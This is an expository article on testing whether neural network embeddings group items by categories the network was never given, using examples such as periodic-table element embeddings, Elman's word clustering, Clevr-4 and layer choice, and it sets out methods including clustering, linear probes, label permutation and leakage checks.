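# Testing whether a neural network's embeddings group items by categories it was never given

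## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

A trained neural network turns each item, such as a word, an image, a cell or a chemical element, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Items that play similar roles in the training data tend to get similar embeddings, so researchers study embeddings to find out what a network has learned. They often do this by comparing the embeddings with a known grouping that the network was never given. The comparison needs care because a match can have several causes, and embeddings that don't match the grouping can still have a good deal of structure.

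The periodic table is a clear example. *Atom2Vec* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) built vectors for the elements using only the formulas of known compounds. The vectors for 34 main-group elements clustered largely by their columns in the table, although the three middle columns (III, IV and V) merged. Those vectors came from a matrix factorisation, not a neural network, but networks produce similar groupings. *Element similarity in high-dimensional materials representations* (Onwuli, Hegde and colleagues, 2023) plotted element vectors from several sources, including MEGNet, a network trained to predict the formation energies of crystals. The lanthanoids grouped together in every set plotted except the one made of random numbers. The plots in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026), which covers newer networks for simulating atoms, also show the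 learned element embeddings separating by periodic group and block.

People can easily read too much into plots like these, because we readily see groups and a two-dimensional picture of a space with 16 or 200 dimensions leaves out most of that space.

### The basic terms

An embedding is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d) that represents one item. It comes from either the network's input table or a hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Many networks receive an item as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the item's own position and 0 everywhere else. Any two one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so every pair of items is equally different in the input. The first layer of weights maps each one-hot vector to an embedding, and some pairs of embeddings end up closer than others.

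Closeness here means a small distance. The most familiar choice is the Euclidean distance,

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²),

which for one-dimensional embeddings is just the gap between two numbers.

A cluster is a group that an algorithm finds from the embeddings alone. A category is a group that people defined beforehand, such as "halogen" or "verb". A category is withheld if it is used only to score the result, never as a training target or an input label.

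A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on category labels. The investigator freezes the network and gives each category c a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c. The probe assigns an item with embedding x to the category with the highest w_c · x + b_c. With two categories, the boundary between them is flat, which means a point if the embeddings lie on a line, or a straight line if they lie on a plane. The investigator fits the weights and constants on some labelled items and measures accuracy on others.

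### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A researcher can ask three different questions about the embeddings. Do the items form clusters that match the categories? Do the categories differ in distribution at all, or do the items of category A and those of category B look like two random samples from the same distribution? Can a classifier trained on labels predict an item's category from its embedding? People often treat a yes to any of these questions as a yes to all of them.

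Clustering can miss categories that a two-sample test or a linear probe would detect. For example, houses might be scattered evenly over a strip of land ten kilometres long from east to west and one kilometre wide, with category A filling the northern half and category B the southern half. An algorithm that looks for gaps between groups finds none and returns a single cluster. An algorithm told to make two compact clusters divides the strip into an eastern and a western half, each with about as many A houses as B houses. Neither result reflects the categories. But the categories occupy separate areas, so a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of points share a distribution, will detect the difference given enough houses. A linear probe can sort every house correctly with one line along the centre of the strip.

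The probe succeeds because it uses the labels to decide where to divide the data. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that compares the two methods directly, notes that a probe can divide even perfectly evenly spread data, while density-based clustering needs thinly populated regions between density peaks.

If clusters match the categories better than chance, or a probe beats chance on items it was not fitted to, the two categories' embeddings must be distributed differently. But either method can succeed where the other fails. Suppose the B items form a ring around the A items with empty space in between. A clustering algorithm that splits items at gaps recovers both groups perfectly, but a linear probe makes many mistakes because no straight line separates them.

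Real networks show the same split. The thesis ran 90,000 photographs from 300 classes through Image GPT, a network trained to predict pixels without class labels. Density clusters in the network's embeddings matched the classes no better than chance at any layer. But around layer 20, about 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with roughly one in 300 if the labels were unrelated to the embeddings. Someone who ran only the clustering would have wrongly concluded that the embeddings didn't reflect the classes. The network's developers had found that linear probes also work best in the middle layers.

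Language models behave similarly with emotions. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) took 36,308 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 28 categories (27 emotions plus "neutral") and extracted embeddings from seven open language models. When they grouped the embeddings into 28 clusters, the best agreement with the human labels in any layer was only 0.17 to 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Linear probes on the same embeddings reached a macro F1 of 0.36 to 0.40. Macro F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the categories, so rare emotions count as much as common ones, and always answering "neutral" would score about 0.02. The dominant split in the embeddings was mostly between positive and negative feeling.

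This case is less clean than Image GPT because the prompt asked each model to identify the emotion. It is a better example of how the methods diverge than of what a network finds unprompted.

### Label permutation

A score means little without knowing how unrelated labels would score. *Model Agnostic Graph Prompt Learning for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) reports a purity of 0.73 for clusters of learned element embeddings against the blocks of the periodic table. This means that if each cluster is named after its most common block, 73% of the elements get the right name. For comparison, putting all the elements in one cluster would give a purity of about a third, because the largest block holds about a third of the elements.

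Label permutation supplies the missing baseline. The investigator computes the score with the true labels, then leaves the embeddings where they are, shuffles the labels among the items and computes the score again, many times over. Shuffling preserves the size of every category and the shape of the cloud of points. It destroys only the link between them. If there was no such link to begin with, the true labelling is just one more shuffle, and its score has no reason to stand out. With m shuffles, of which b score at least as high as the true labels, the p-value is

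p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The added 1 counts the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements.

Iyer and colleagues applied this logic to families of emotions. Emotions from the same broad family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as emotions from different families. They reassigned emotions to families 10,000 times, keeping the family sizes fixed, and obtained p = 0.0001 in every model, the lowest value possible with 10,000 shuffles. A small p-value from such a test shows that labels and embeddings are related, but not whether training created the relation. With thousands of items, even a weak relation will produce a small p-value.

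### Eight items to calculate with

A very small data set makes it possible to check every step by hand. It has eight items with one-dimensional embeddings, four in each category:

| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |

Category A has items at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and category B has items at 5, 7, 8 and 9. The A item at 6 is deliberately placed between two B items so that the categories overlap. There are only 70 ways to label four of the eight items A, so a permutation test can check all of them instead of shuffling the labels at random.

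### Two early experiments

The idea of looking inside a network for categories it was never given is about as old as the training method that made such networks practical. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Each fact had the form "person, relationship, person", such as Colin, aunt, and the name of his aunt. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the trees' 104 facts. The input was one-hot, so it gave no information about anyone's age, nationality or place in the family.

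Each person's input unit fed six hidden units, and Hinton inspected the weights into those units by eye. One unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network correctly answered all four facts left out of training in one run and three of them in another.

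None of the six units for the first person encoded sex, even though the network had learned relationships such as aunt and uncle. Hinton's explanation was that each of the 12 relationship words already fixes the sex of the person in the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the units for relationships was in fact devoted to the sex of the answer. A category can therefore be real and relevant to the subject but leave no visible trace because the task doesn't require it.

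Nationality in the same network shows that embeddings may not cluster by a category even when it can be read from them. A single unit is enough to tell the English from the Italians, but most of the other units did not encode the distinction, so each English person's embedding was close to that of their Italian counterpart. A clustering of the 24 people could easily have grouped them by generation or family branch and missed nationality.

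*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) used a clustering algorithm, which Hinton had not done. Elman's network read sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word, using a copy of its previous hidden state as memory. Its vocabulary was 29 nouns and verbs, again encoded as one-hot vectors, and a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words each. After six passes through this text, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and recorded the activations of the 150 hidden units at every word. Averaging each word's activations over all its occurrences gave one embedding per word. Elman then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items first and builds up a tree.

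The tree split into verbs and nouns, though the words had no word-class labels. Within the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. The verbs divided by whether they take a direct object.

Elman included an objection from Tony Plate in a footnote. A hidden state in this kind of network depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow the same sorts of words. The average hidden states for words of the same class could therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all roughly 27,000 individual hidden states without averaging, and reported the same tree, with no occurrence of any word on a branch belonging to another word. This addresses the concern about averaging but does not fully settle whether learning produced the groups, since Elman reported no run with an untrained network.

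Another of Elman's results bears on the same doubt. Elman replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the trained network with learning switched off. "Zog" took the same place in the tree as "man". Elman reasonably read this as sensible generalisation, but the network had never trained on "zog", so the word's position must have come from the contexts it appeared in.

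The word classes were also built into the data, because the program generated its sentences from templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later study of the same type of network, tried many ways of clustering the hidden units and got similar results from most of them. It concluded that the categories appear to be implicit in the statistics of the word sequences. A network that recovers such categories has still accomplished something, but the result is partly due to the structure of the text.

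These doubts affect the order in which the work is best done. The investigator first fixes the categories, before seeing any result, and checks that nothing in training revealed them to the network. The next steps are to choose a layer and a distance measure, extract the embeddings, cluster them and score the clustering, and then test separately for differences in distribution. The investigator then runs controls, including the untrained network missing from Elman's study, to see whether something other than learning could explain the outcome. Comparing architectures is worthwhile only after these controls, and interpreting a match or a failure to match comes last.

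## Choosing categories and checking that the network was never given them

Before testing a category, an investigator needs a reason to expect it in the embeddings. Hinton's family-tree network had no unit for the sex of the first person because the task did not require one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out a general rule for a network simple enough to solve exactly. The rule predicts which distinctions the network learns, in what order, and when a real category does not appear in the embeddings.

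### What a linear network learns, and in what order

The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Each item enters as a one-hot vector x. A weight matrix W₁ turns x into the item's embedding, h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns the embedding into predicted properties, ŷ = W₂h. For a canary, the correct properties y might include "moves" and "flies". After each example, training adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖².

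If the adjustments are small, only the average over the whole training set matters. That average is a table Σ with one row per property and one column per item. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler ones, called modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items (v) with a pattern over the properties (u). One mode might place animals at one end and plants at the other, and pair this contrast with the ability to move. The singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

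Saxe and colleagues showed that the network learns each mode separately. If a mode starts with a small strength a₀, its strength after t passes through the data is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at s. Starting from a small strength ε, a mode comes within ε of its final value after a time of about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε), so a mode with twice the singular value takes roughly half as long. The embedding of item i has the coordinate √a(t)·vᵢ along each mode, up to a rotation that leaves all distances unchanged.

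When items form a hierarchy, broad distinctions usually have larger singular values than fine ones because they account for more of the table, so the network learns them first. A nonlinear network in earlier work also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. This order depends on the hidden layer, because a network with a single weight matrix learns all its modes at about the same time.

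### A four-item example

Saxe and colleagues illustrated the theory with four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No row says "animal" or "plant". The modes follow from counting shared properties. Every item has three properties, the two animals share two, the two plants share two, and an animal and a plant share only one. For each pattern v, the squared singular value comes from adding and subtracting these counts:

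| Mode | Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | Distinction | s² | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | none | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 2.65 |
| 2 | ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | animal or plant | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1.73 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | canary or salmon | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | oak or rose | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Mode 1 gives all four items the same coordinate, so it has no effect on distances. Modes 3 and 4 have equal singular values and grow together, so a₃ = a₄. The squared distance between the canary and the salmon is then 2a₃, and the squared distance between the canary and the oak is a₂ + a₃. The two animals are closer to each other than to the plants exactly when a₂ is larger than a₃. With every mode starting at a strength of 0.01, the formula for a(t) gives:

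| Time | a₂ | a₃ | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 1.5τ | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.8 |
| End of training | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 1.2 |

The animals and plants form separate groups even though the network only predicted properties. The grouping is clearest partway through training, when the network has learned most of the broad distinction and little of the finer ones.

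Deleting "moves" and "has roots" from the table removes the grouping. Each item then has two properties, one shared by all four items and one of its own, so modes 2, 3 and 4 all have s² = 2 − 1 = 1. These modes grow at the same rate, so the four items stay equally far apart throughout training. The canary's embedding is no closer to the salmon's than to the oak's, even though the canary and the salmon are both animals.

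### When a real category leaves no trace

In this kind of network, then, a category appears only if it covaries with the training target, which means that its members tend to share properties the network has to predict. A weak tendency may not be enough. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden in a large, noisy table of N_o items and N_f properties. The category has K_o items and K_f characteristic properties. A member has each characteristic property with probability p, and all other combinations of item and property occur with a lower probability q. Whether the network learns the category depends on one number, its coherence:

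C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o·K_f / √(N_o·N_f).

The network learns a category only if C is above 1, and learns it more accurately as C rises. For example, with 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the term in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 items with 40 characteristic properties then has C = 1,600/1,265 = 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items with 30 characteristic properties has C = 0.71, so the network does not learn it, even though its members have those properties three times as often as other items do.

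A similar account applies to language models, which predict words rather than lists of properties. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) replaces the item-property table with a table of which words ever follow which contexts. If n of the V words in the vocabulary can follow a context, the entry is 1 − n/V for those words and −n/V for the rest. Under idealised conditions, including embeddings with at least as many dimensions as there are words, the word embeddings line up with the modes of this table. In toy sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the strongest mode separated animals from plants and the next separated mammals from other animals.

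The theory makes assumptions that real networks often break, including that training starts from small random weights. Many different pairs of weight matrices make identical predictions, because the second matrix can undo any invertible change to the embeddings. A network can thus solve its task perfectly with embeddings that don't reflect the structure of the data. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks started from small weights ended with nearly the same similarities among items, while two started from large weights did not.

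Another assumption is that all pairs of inputs are equally similar. This is true of one-hot inputs but not of images or sentences, so a category can reach the embeddings through the inputs as well as through the target. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) built a dataset whose targets alone give a network no reason to group examples by colour or shape. Each of the 800 training examples consisted of an identification number and a description, such as "dark red, small circle", that combined a shade of one of two colours with a variety of one of four shapes. The network had to predict one of eight labels, each standing for a combination of colour and shape. As targets, "red circle" and "red square" were no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star".

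The embeddings nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape early in training, probably because the examples had words such as "dark red" in common. With enough training, the larger networks moved towards placing all eight labels equally far apart, and the grouping weakened. Someone who examined only the final network could easily have missed the grouping. An investigator should therefore record how far training had gone when the embeddings were extracted, and examine earlier versions of the network if they exist.

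### The periodic table as a test case

This reasoning applies well to chemistry because elements in the same column of the periodic table tend to form similar compounds. Almost any property of a compound that a network might predict therefore varies with the columns of its elements.

Atom2Vec applies a matrix factorisation, SVD, directly to data from chemical formulas. Zhou and colleagues went through a database of about 60,000 inorganic compounds and recorded each element together with its surroundings in the formula. Bi₂Se₃ gives two records: two bismuth atoms alongside Se₃, and three selenium atoms alongside Bi₂. The table had 85 rows for elements and 54,032 columns for surroundings. They scaled each row to length 1, took the SVD and kept the strongest modes, 20 of them for the main-group elements. Elements that occur in the same surroundings have similar rows, so they get similar vectors.

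The paper overstates the result when it describes the clusters as "exactly the same" as the groups of the periodic table. The clustering merges columns III, IV and V. Thallium, from column III, also lies close to the alkali metals, and lead, from column IV, lies near the alkaline earth metals. But the vectors contain information that the clustering missed, since one of their 20 dimensions picks out column IV, the carbon family.

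SchNet is a neural network that predicts the properties of molecules and crystals from the types and positions of their atoms. In *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks*, Schütt, Gastegger and colleagues (2018) trained it on crystals that together contained 89 elements. Each element began with a random vector, so the starting values contained no chemical information. After training, the main-group elements tended to cluster by column of the periodic table. Columns I to V formed the clearest clusters, while VI to VIII were more scattered. Within some columns, the elements were also ordered roughly from light to heavy.

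This looks almost like the reverse of Atom2Vec, which separated columns VI and VII well and merged III to V. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues clustered 20-dimensional vectors, while Schütt and colleagues judged a two-dimensional plot that captured only about 20% of the variation in the embeddings.

The evidence from MEGNet avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a two-dimensional plot. In *Graph Networks as a Universal Machine Learning Framework for Molecules and Crystals*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2018) trained the network to predict the formation energies of 60,000 crystals, then computed the correlation between every pair of its 16-dimensional element vectors. Alkali metals, halogens, lanthanoids and other families were most similar to members of their own family. Two lanthanoids, europium and ytterbium, were closer to the alkaline earth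 metals, which fits their chemistry because both readily form +2 ions. The families became less distinct when the researchers added more processing blocks to the network. They suggest this happens because each atom's vector then depends on a wider region of the crystal, so the crystal's geometry obscures the chemical similarities between elements.

In *Element2Vec*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) built embeddings from the Wikipedia article on each element. A language model sorted the sentences of each article into eight topics, such as thermal or chemical properties, and wrote a short summary of the whole article. A second model turned each topic, together with the summary, into a vector. In two-dimensional plots, the combined topic vectors grouped the elements by family more tightly than a single vector for the whole article did.

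This is much weaker evidence that a network can find the families on its own. The Wikipedia article on sodium calls it an alkali metal and gives its group number, so a vector made from the article can reflect the family because the text names it. The embedding model was probably also trained on many other descriptions of the periodic table. SchNet and MEGNet were given no such descriptions, so they could learn the families only from how atoms behave in crystals.

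The measurements in *Element2Vec* are weaker too. Besides the plots, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to sort elements into ten families and reported the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one family. Entropy measures the classifier's confidence, so it can be low even when the predicted families are wrong. The embeddings may still be useful for predicting missing properties, which was the paper's main purpose.

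### What "never given" can mean

Researchers use "never given" for three quite different situations. The difference matters because each supports a different conclusion.

In the simplest case, the network trains on the items but never receives their categories. SchNet, for example, trained on many crystals containing sodium but was given no label for alkali metals. If the embeddings match the categories and the usual controls rule out other explanations, the investigator can conclude that training on this target and these data arranged these items by category. The result is not evidence about items the network has not seen.

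The main risk is that the input already contains the category in another form. Zhou and colleagues compared their vectors with descriptors made from each element's position in the periodic table. A network that received those descriptors as input would have been given the categories. SchNet and MEGNet receive each element's atomic number, but only to select a vector from a table, so neighbouring numbers don't start out with similar vectors. The investigator should list every input, including prompts and metadata, and ask whether someone could work out the category from them. Clustering the raw inputs in the same way as the embeddings is also a useful check.

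A stricter test uses items and categories that are both new to the network. A match then supports the broader claim that what the network learned from other material also separates categories absent from its training. Computer vision has a field devoted to this problem. In novel category discovery, a system receives labelled images from some categories and has to group unlabelled images that belong to entirely different categories. In generalized category discovery, the unlabelled images come from both old and new categories.

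Even in category discovery, the system gets some information about the categories it has to find. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman) gives the example of a supermarket that has labelled its spaghetti and penne. The system should then separate macaroni from fusilli by shape, rather than sort the packets by colour. It was never given the category "fusilli", but the existing labels show that pasta should be grouped by shape.

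It is hard to be sure that a category is new to a large pretrained network. *CLUBench* (2026), a benchmark of clustering methods, compares methods on embeddings from three widely used pretrained image models, including ResNet and CLIP. It notes that two of its image collections, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs, overlap with the data used to pretrain such networks. The standard ResNet is trained on the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. High scores for ResNet embeddings on ImageNet-Dogs therefore can't show that the network grouped dogs by breed without being given the breeds, because it may have been trained on those breed labels. The investigator should compare both the test items and the category names with the training data. If the training data are not public, items created after training ended are a safer choice.

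Language models are usually a third case. No one trains them to output the category, but their training text states it. A model trained to predict the words in "sodium is an alkali" has in effect trained on the label for sodium, even though no data set lists it as a label. CLIP is similar because it learned to match images with captions, which often name what is in the picture. If the embedding groups match the categories in these models, that shows the embeddings are organised by information available in the text, but not that the model inferred the categories from how the items behave.

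If the training text is available, the investigator can search it for sentences that contain both an item and its category. Removing those sentences and training a small model on the rest is a stronger check, though indirect clues will remain. With a closed model, the investigator can use invented items, as Elman did with "zog". For example, a prompt might describe a made-up element only by the compounds it forms. If the element's embedding lands near those of the right chemical family, its label cannot have come from the training text, although the model may still rely on textbook statements about which compounds each family forms.

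### Several correct groupings of the same items

A withheld category is only one way to sort the items. Saxe and colleagues noted that the distinction between male and female applies across the hierarchy of species, and that a linear network learns such a distinction as a separate mode. If a clustering algorithm puts each item in a single cluster, its clusters must mainly follow one grouping or mix several.

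Vaze and colleagues built Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated images, to study this problem. Each image shows one to ten objects and has one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A program chose the shape, texture, colour and number of objects independently, so knowing an image's shape doesn't help predict its colour. The images can therefore be grouped in four equally valid ways, each with ten categories.

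The researchers extracted embeddings from ten pretrained networks and ran k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of compact clusters. They then paired each cluster with one category in the way that gave the most correct images. Chance is slightly above 10%. Six of the networks scored as follows, in per cent:

| Network | Pretraining | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
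| DINOv2 | 142 million images, no labels | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 11.8 | 96.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| CLIP | 400 million images with captions | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| SWaV | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 13.1 | 65.5 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

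Nine of the ten networks grouped the images mainly by shape, and MAE grouped them by colour. None came close to recovering texture or count. An investigator would have judged DINOv2 nearly perfect with shape as the withheld category, but a failure with colour.

Comparing DINO and MAE is especially informative because they have the same type of architecture and were trained on the same photographs, so they differ mainly in their training task. MAE fills in hidden parts of an image, which it can't do well without getting the colours right. DINO learns to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, including versions with changed colours, which encourages it to disregard colour. This is probably why their preferences differ, and it fits the principle that embeddings reflect distinctions the training target depends on.

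The low clustering scores for colour don't rule out information about colour in the embeddings, because clusters that follow shape can't also follow an independent attribute. *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain colour information, though the evidence is weak because it comes from a plot. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's general embeddings, the colours of Clevr-4 images are badly mixed, but they form compact, separate groups after the researchers adapt the representation to colour using a set of text vectors.

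Models that receive an explicit instruction can recover all four groupings to some degree. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) describes a system that used a vision-language model and a language model to sort 10,531 Clevr-4 images by one stated criterion at a time. The researchers measured agreement with adjusted mutual information (AMI), where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. When the instruction was to sort by shape, agreement with the true shapes was 277 times as high as with any other attribute. For texture, the factor was 8.5. Count was the hardest, with an AMI of 0.297. The average AMI across all mismatched pairs of criterion and attribute was 0.010. Because the instruction names the criterion, this does not test withheld categories, but it does show that the images support all four groupings. A pretrained network's failure to cluster by colour therefore comes from the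 network and the method.

### Two categories mixed in one score

Scoring two taxonomies together can cause problems, as a study of logical formulas shows. In *Transfer Learning from Foundational Optimization Embeddings to Unsupervised SAT Representations*, Pal and Kadıoğlu (2026) embedded 1,400 formulas with Forge, a network that represents a problem as a graph of constraints and variables and learns, without labels, to reconstruct that graph. The formulas came from seven families of problems, with 100 satisfiable and 100 unsatisfiable formulas in each. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables makes it true.

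Several versions of the network were tested, and they fit different meanings of "never given". One was trained only on optimisation problems, so its training included neither the test formulas nor their families. Another was trained on 28,781 formulas from the same benchmark, which included the seven families but not the test formulas.

Pal and Kadıoğlu clustered the embeddings and compared the clusters with 14 groups, one for each combination of family and satisfiability. Their main measure was normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 for a perfect match. They also reported purity:

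| Representation | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averages of the input features, no learning | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Forge trained on optimisation problems | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| The same weights with features designed for formulas | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Forge trained on formulas | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The combined score can't establish that these results are strong for both family and satisfiability. Suppose a clustering separated all seven families perfectly, then split each into two equal halves at random. It would contain no information about satisfiability, yet its NMI would be ln 7/ln 14 = 0.74. Its purity would be about 0.5, so the higher purities in the table suggest that the real clusters reflect satisfiability in at least some families. Separate scores for family and satisfiability would have shown how strongly.

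In the top row, averages of simple features, such as the number of variables in a clause, reach 0.74 without any learning. Most of the agreement was therefore available in the inputs, and training on formulas added 0.05.

A two-dimensional plot in the same paper looks more favourable than the scores. For the version trained on formulas, Pal and Kadıoğlu count 13 compact, well-separated clusters in the plot, with only one family mixing its satisfiable and unsatisfiable members. If the clustering algorithm had found those 13 groups, purity would have been above 0.9 instead of 0.66. The algorithm evidently grouped the items differently, and the scores are the better guide to what it found.

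### What to settle before looking at the embeddings

The investigator should write down the taxonomy before seeing any embeddings. Otherwise it is too easy to notice something the clusters have in common and present it as the category under test. Trying many taxonomies can also produce a false match. If the investigator tests 20 unrelated taxonomies, each at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Where several taxonomies are plausible, as in Clevr-4, the investigator should name them all in advance and report a separate score for each.

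The written taxonomy should also specify how detailed the categories are and how to classify borderline items. "Animal" and "bird" are both reasonable categories, but a network may separate one and not the other. Hydrogen is not a metal, but most periodic tables place it above the alkali metals. In SchNet's embeddings, it lay apart from the rest of that column. Deciding whether to count hydrogen as a member after seeing the embeddings would bias the score.

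The record should also include category sizes, because they determine how well a trivial clustering would do and show how much the result depends on a few items. In the Atom2Vec study, the 34 main-group elements average about five per column, so one misplaced element is about a fifth of its category.

Finally, the investigator should list the properties that correlate with the category, because the embeddings may follow one of them instead. Clevr-4 was designed to avoid such correlations, but ordinary data are rarely free of them. When *Federated Dataset Simulation* compared groupings of another data set with human labels for cuisine, a grouping by method of preparation had an AMI of 0.092 with those labels, small but well above chance. The list might include frequency and length for words, and the usual charge of the ion and the number of known compounds for elements. The investigator can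 use it to choose later controls and to identify the most informative items. For example, europium and ytterbium are lanthanoids by position but often form ions with the same charge as the alkaline earth metals. In MEGNet, their embeddings are closer to those of the alkaline earths, which suggests that the embeddings follow chemical behaviour more closely than the official families.

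## Extracting embeddings and choosing a distance

A network has more than one embedding for each item. A language model with 30 layers produces at least 31 vectors for every word it reads, and an investigator can average, rescale and compare those vectors in different ways. Any of these choices can change whether the embeddings match the categories, so the investigator should write them down together with the taxonomy.

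### Input table or hidden layer

The input table holds one vector per item, regardless of context. It is the natural source when the items are the network's own input symbols, like the elements in SchNet and MEGNet, because the vectors don't need to be averaged over contexts. But the table can't separate the noun "walk" from the verb, because both have the same vector.

A hidden layer can represent a word's noun and verb uses differently, in a way that varies from word to word. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs and averaged each word's hidden states separately for the two uses. They then split the variation among these averages into parts due to the word, the class (noun or verb) and the specific combination of word and class. Across six language models, the combination accounted for less than 1% of the variation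 at the input layer and 10 to 24% at the deepest layer.

The drawback is that hidden states also depend on context. In the same models, the surrounding text accounted for 56 to 72% of the variation among individual hidden states, so an embedding taken from a single occurrence of a word mostly reflects the sentence it came from. Averaging a word's hidden states over n unrelated contexts divides the variance due to context by n, but, as Plate objected to Elman, the average also includes whatever the contexts of similar words have in common.

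### Which layer

Researchers often extract embeddings from the last layer. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, tested whether it is the best layer for finding categories absent from training. For each of two datasets, they further trained six pretrained image networks on 15 classes, then extracted embeddings of images from five other classes at every stage of the network. One dataset was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, where the five unseen classes were sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses. The other was Chinese calligraphy, with the artists as classes.

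Dyballa and colleagues chose flowers because all six networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which they believed had no classes for flower species. It has classes for daisy and yellow lady's slipper. The latter is an orchid, so one of the five classes was not entirely new.

They used three measures. The first ran k-means with five clusters and compared the clusters with the true classes by NMI. The second was the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to its own class, and the third was the accuracy of a linear probe trained on 500 images and tested on 360. Random guessing would score about 0.20 on the second and third. Each network's best layer scored as follows:

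| Network | Flowers, NMI | Flowers, neighbours | Flowers, probe | Calligraphy, NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| PoolFormer | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| PViT | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| CvT | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Swin | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Swin separated the unseen classes best at its last layer, but ViT did so in its first third, and PViT and PoolFormer at intermediate layers. The best layer was usually the same for both collections and all three measures. Late layers probably specialise in telling the 15 training classes apart, at the expense of other distinctions. High accuracy on the training classes also didn't mean that unseen classes would cluster well. Every network classified the training classes with at least 92% accuracy, yet the flowers barely formed clusters in any of the networks.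 The probe still sorted most of the flowers correctly, which is another case where labels can reveal categories that clustering misses.

Studies of text embeddings also give reason not to use the last layer by default, but they differ on which layer is best. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 16% on average across 32 text-embedding tasks, and that it was often near the middle. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested a partly different set of models and found that scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Its clustering scores generally rose with depth but were very noisy from layer to layer.

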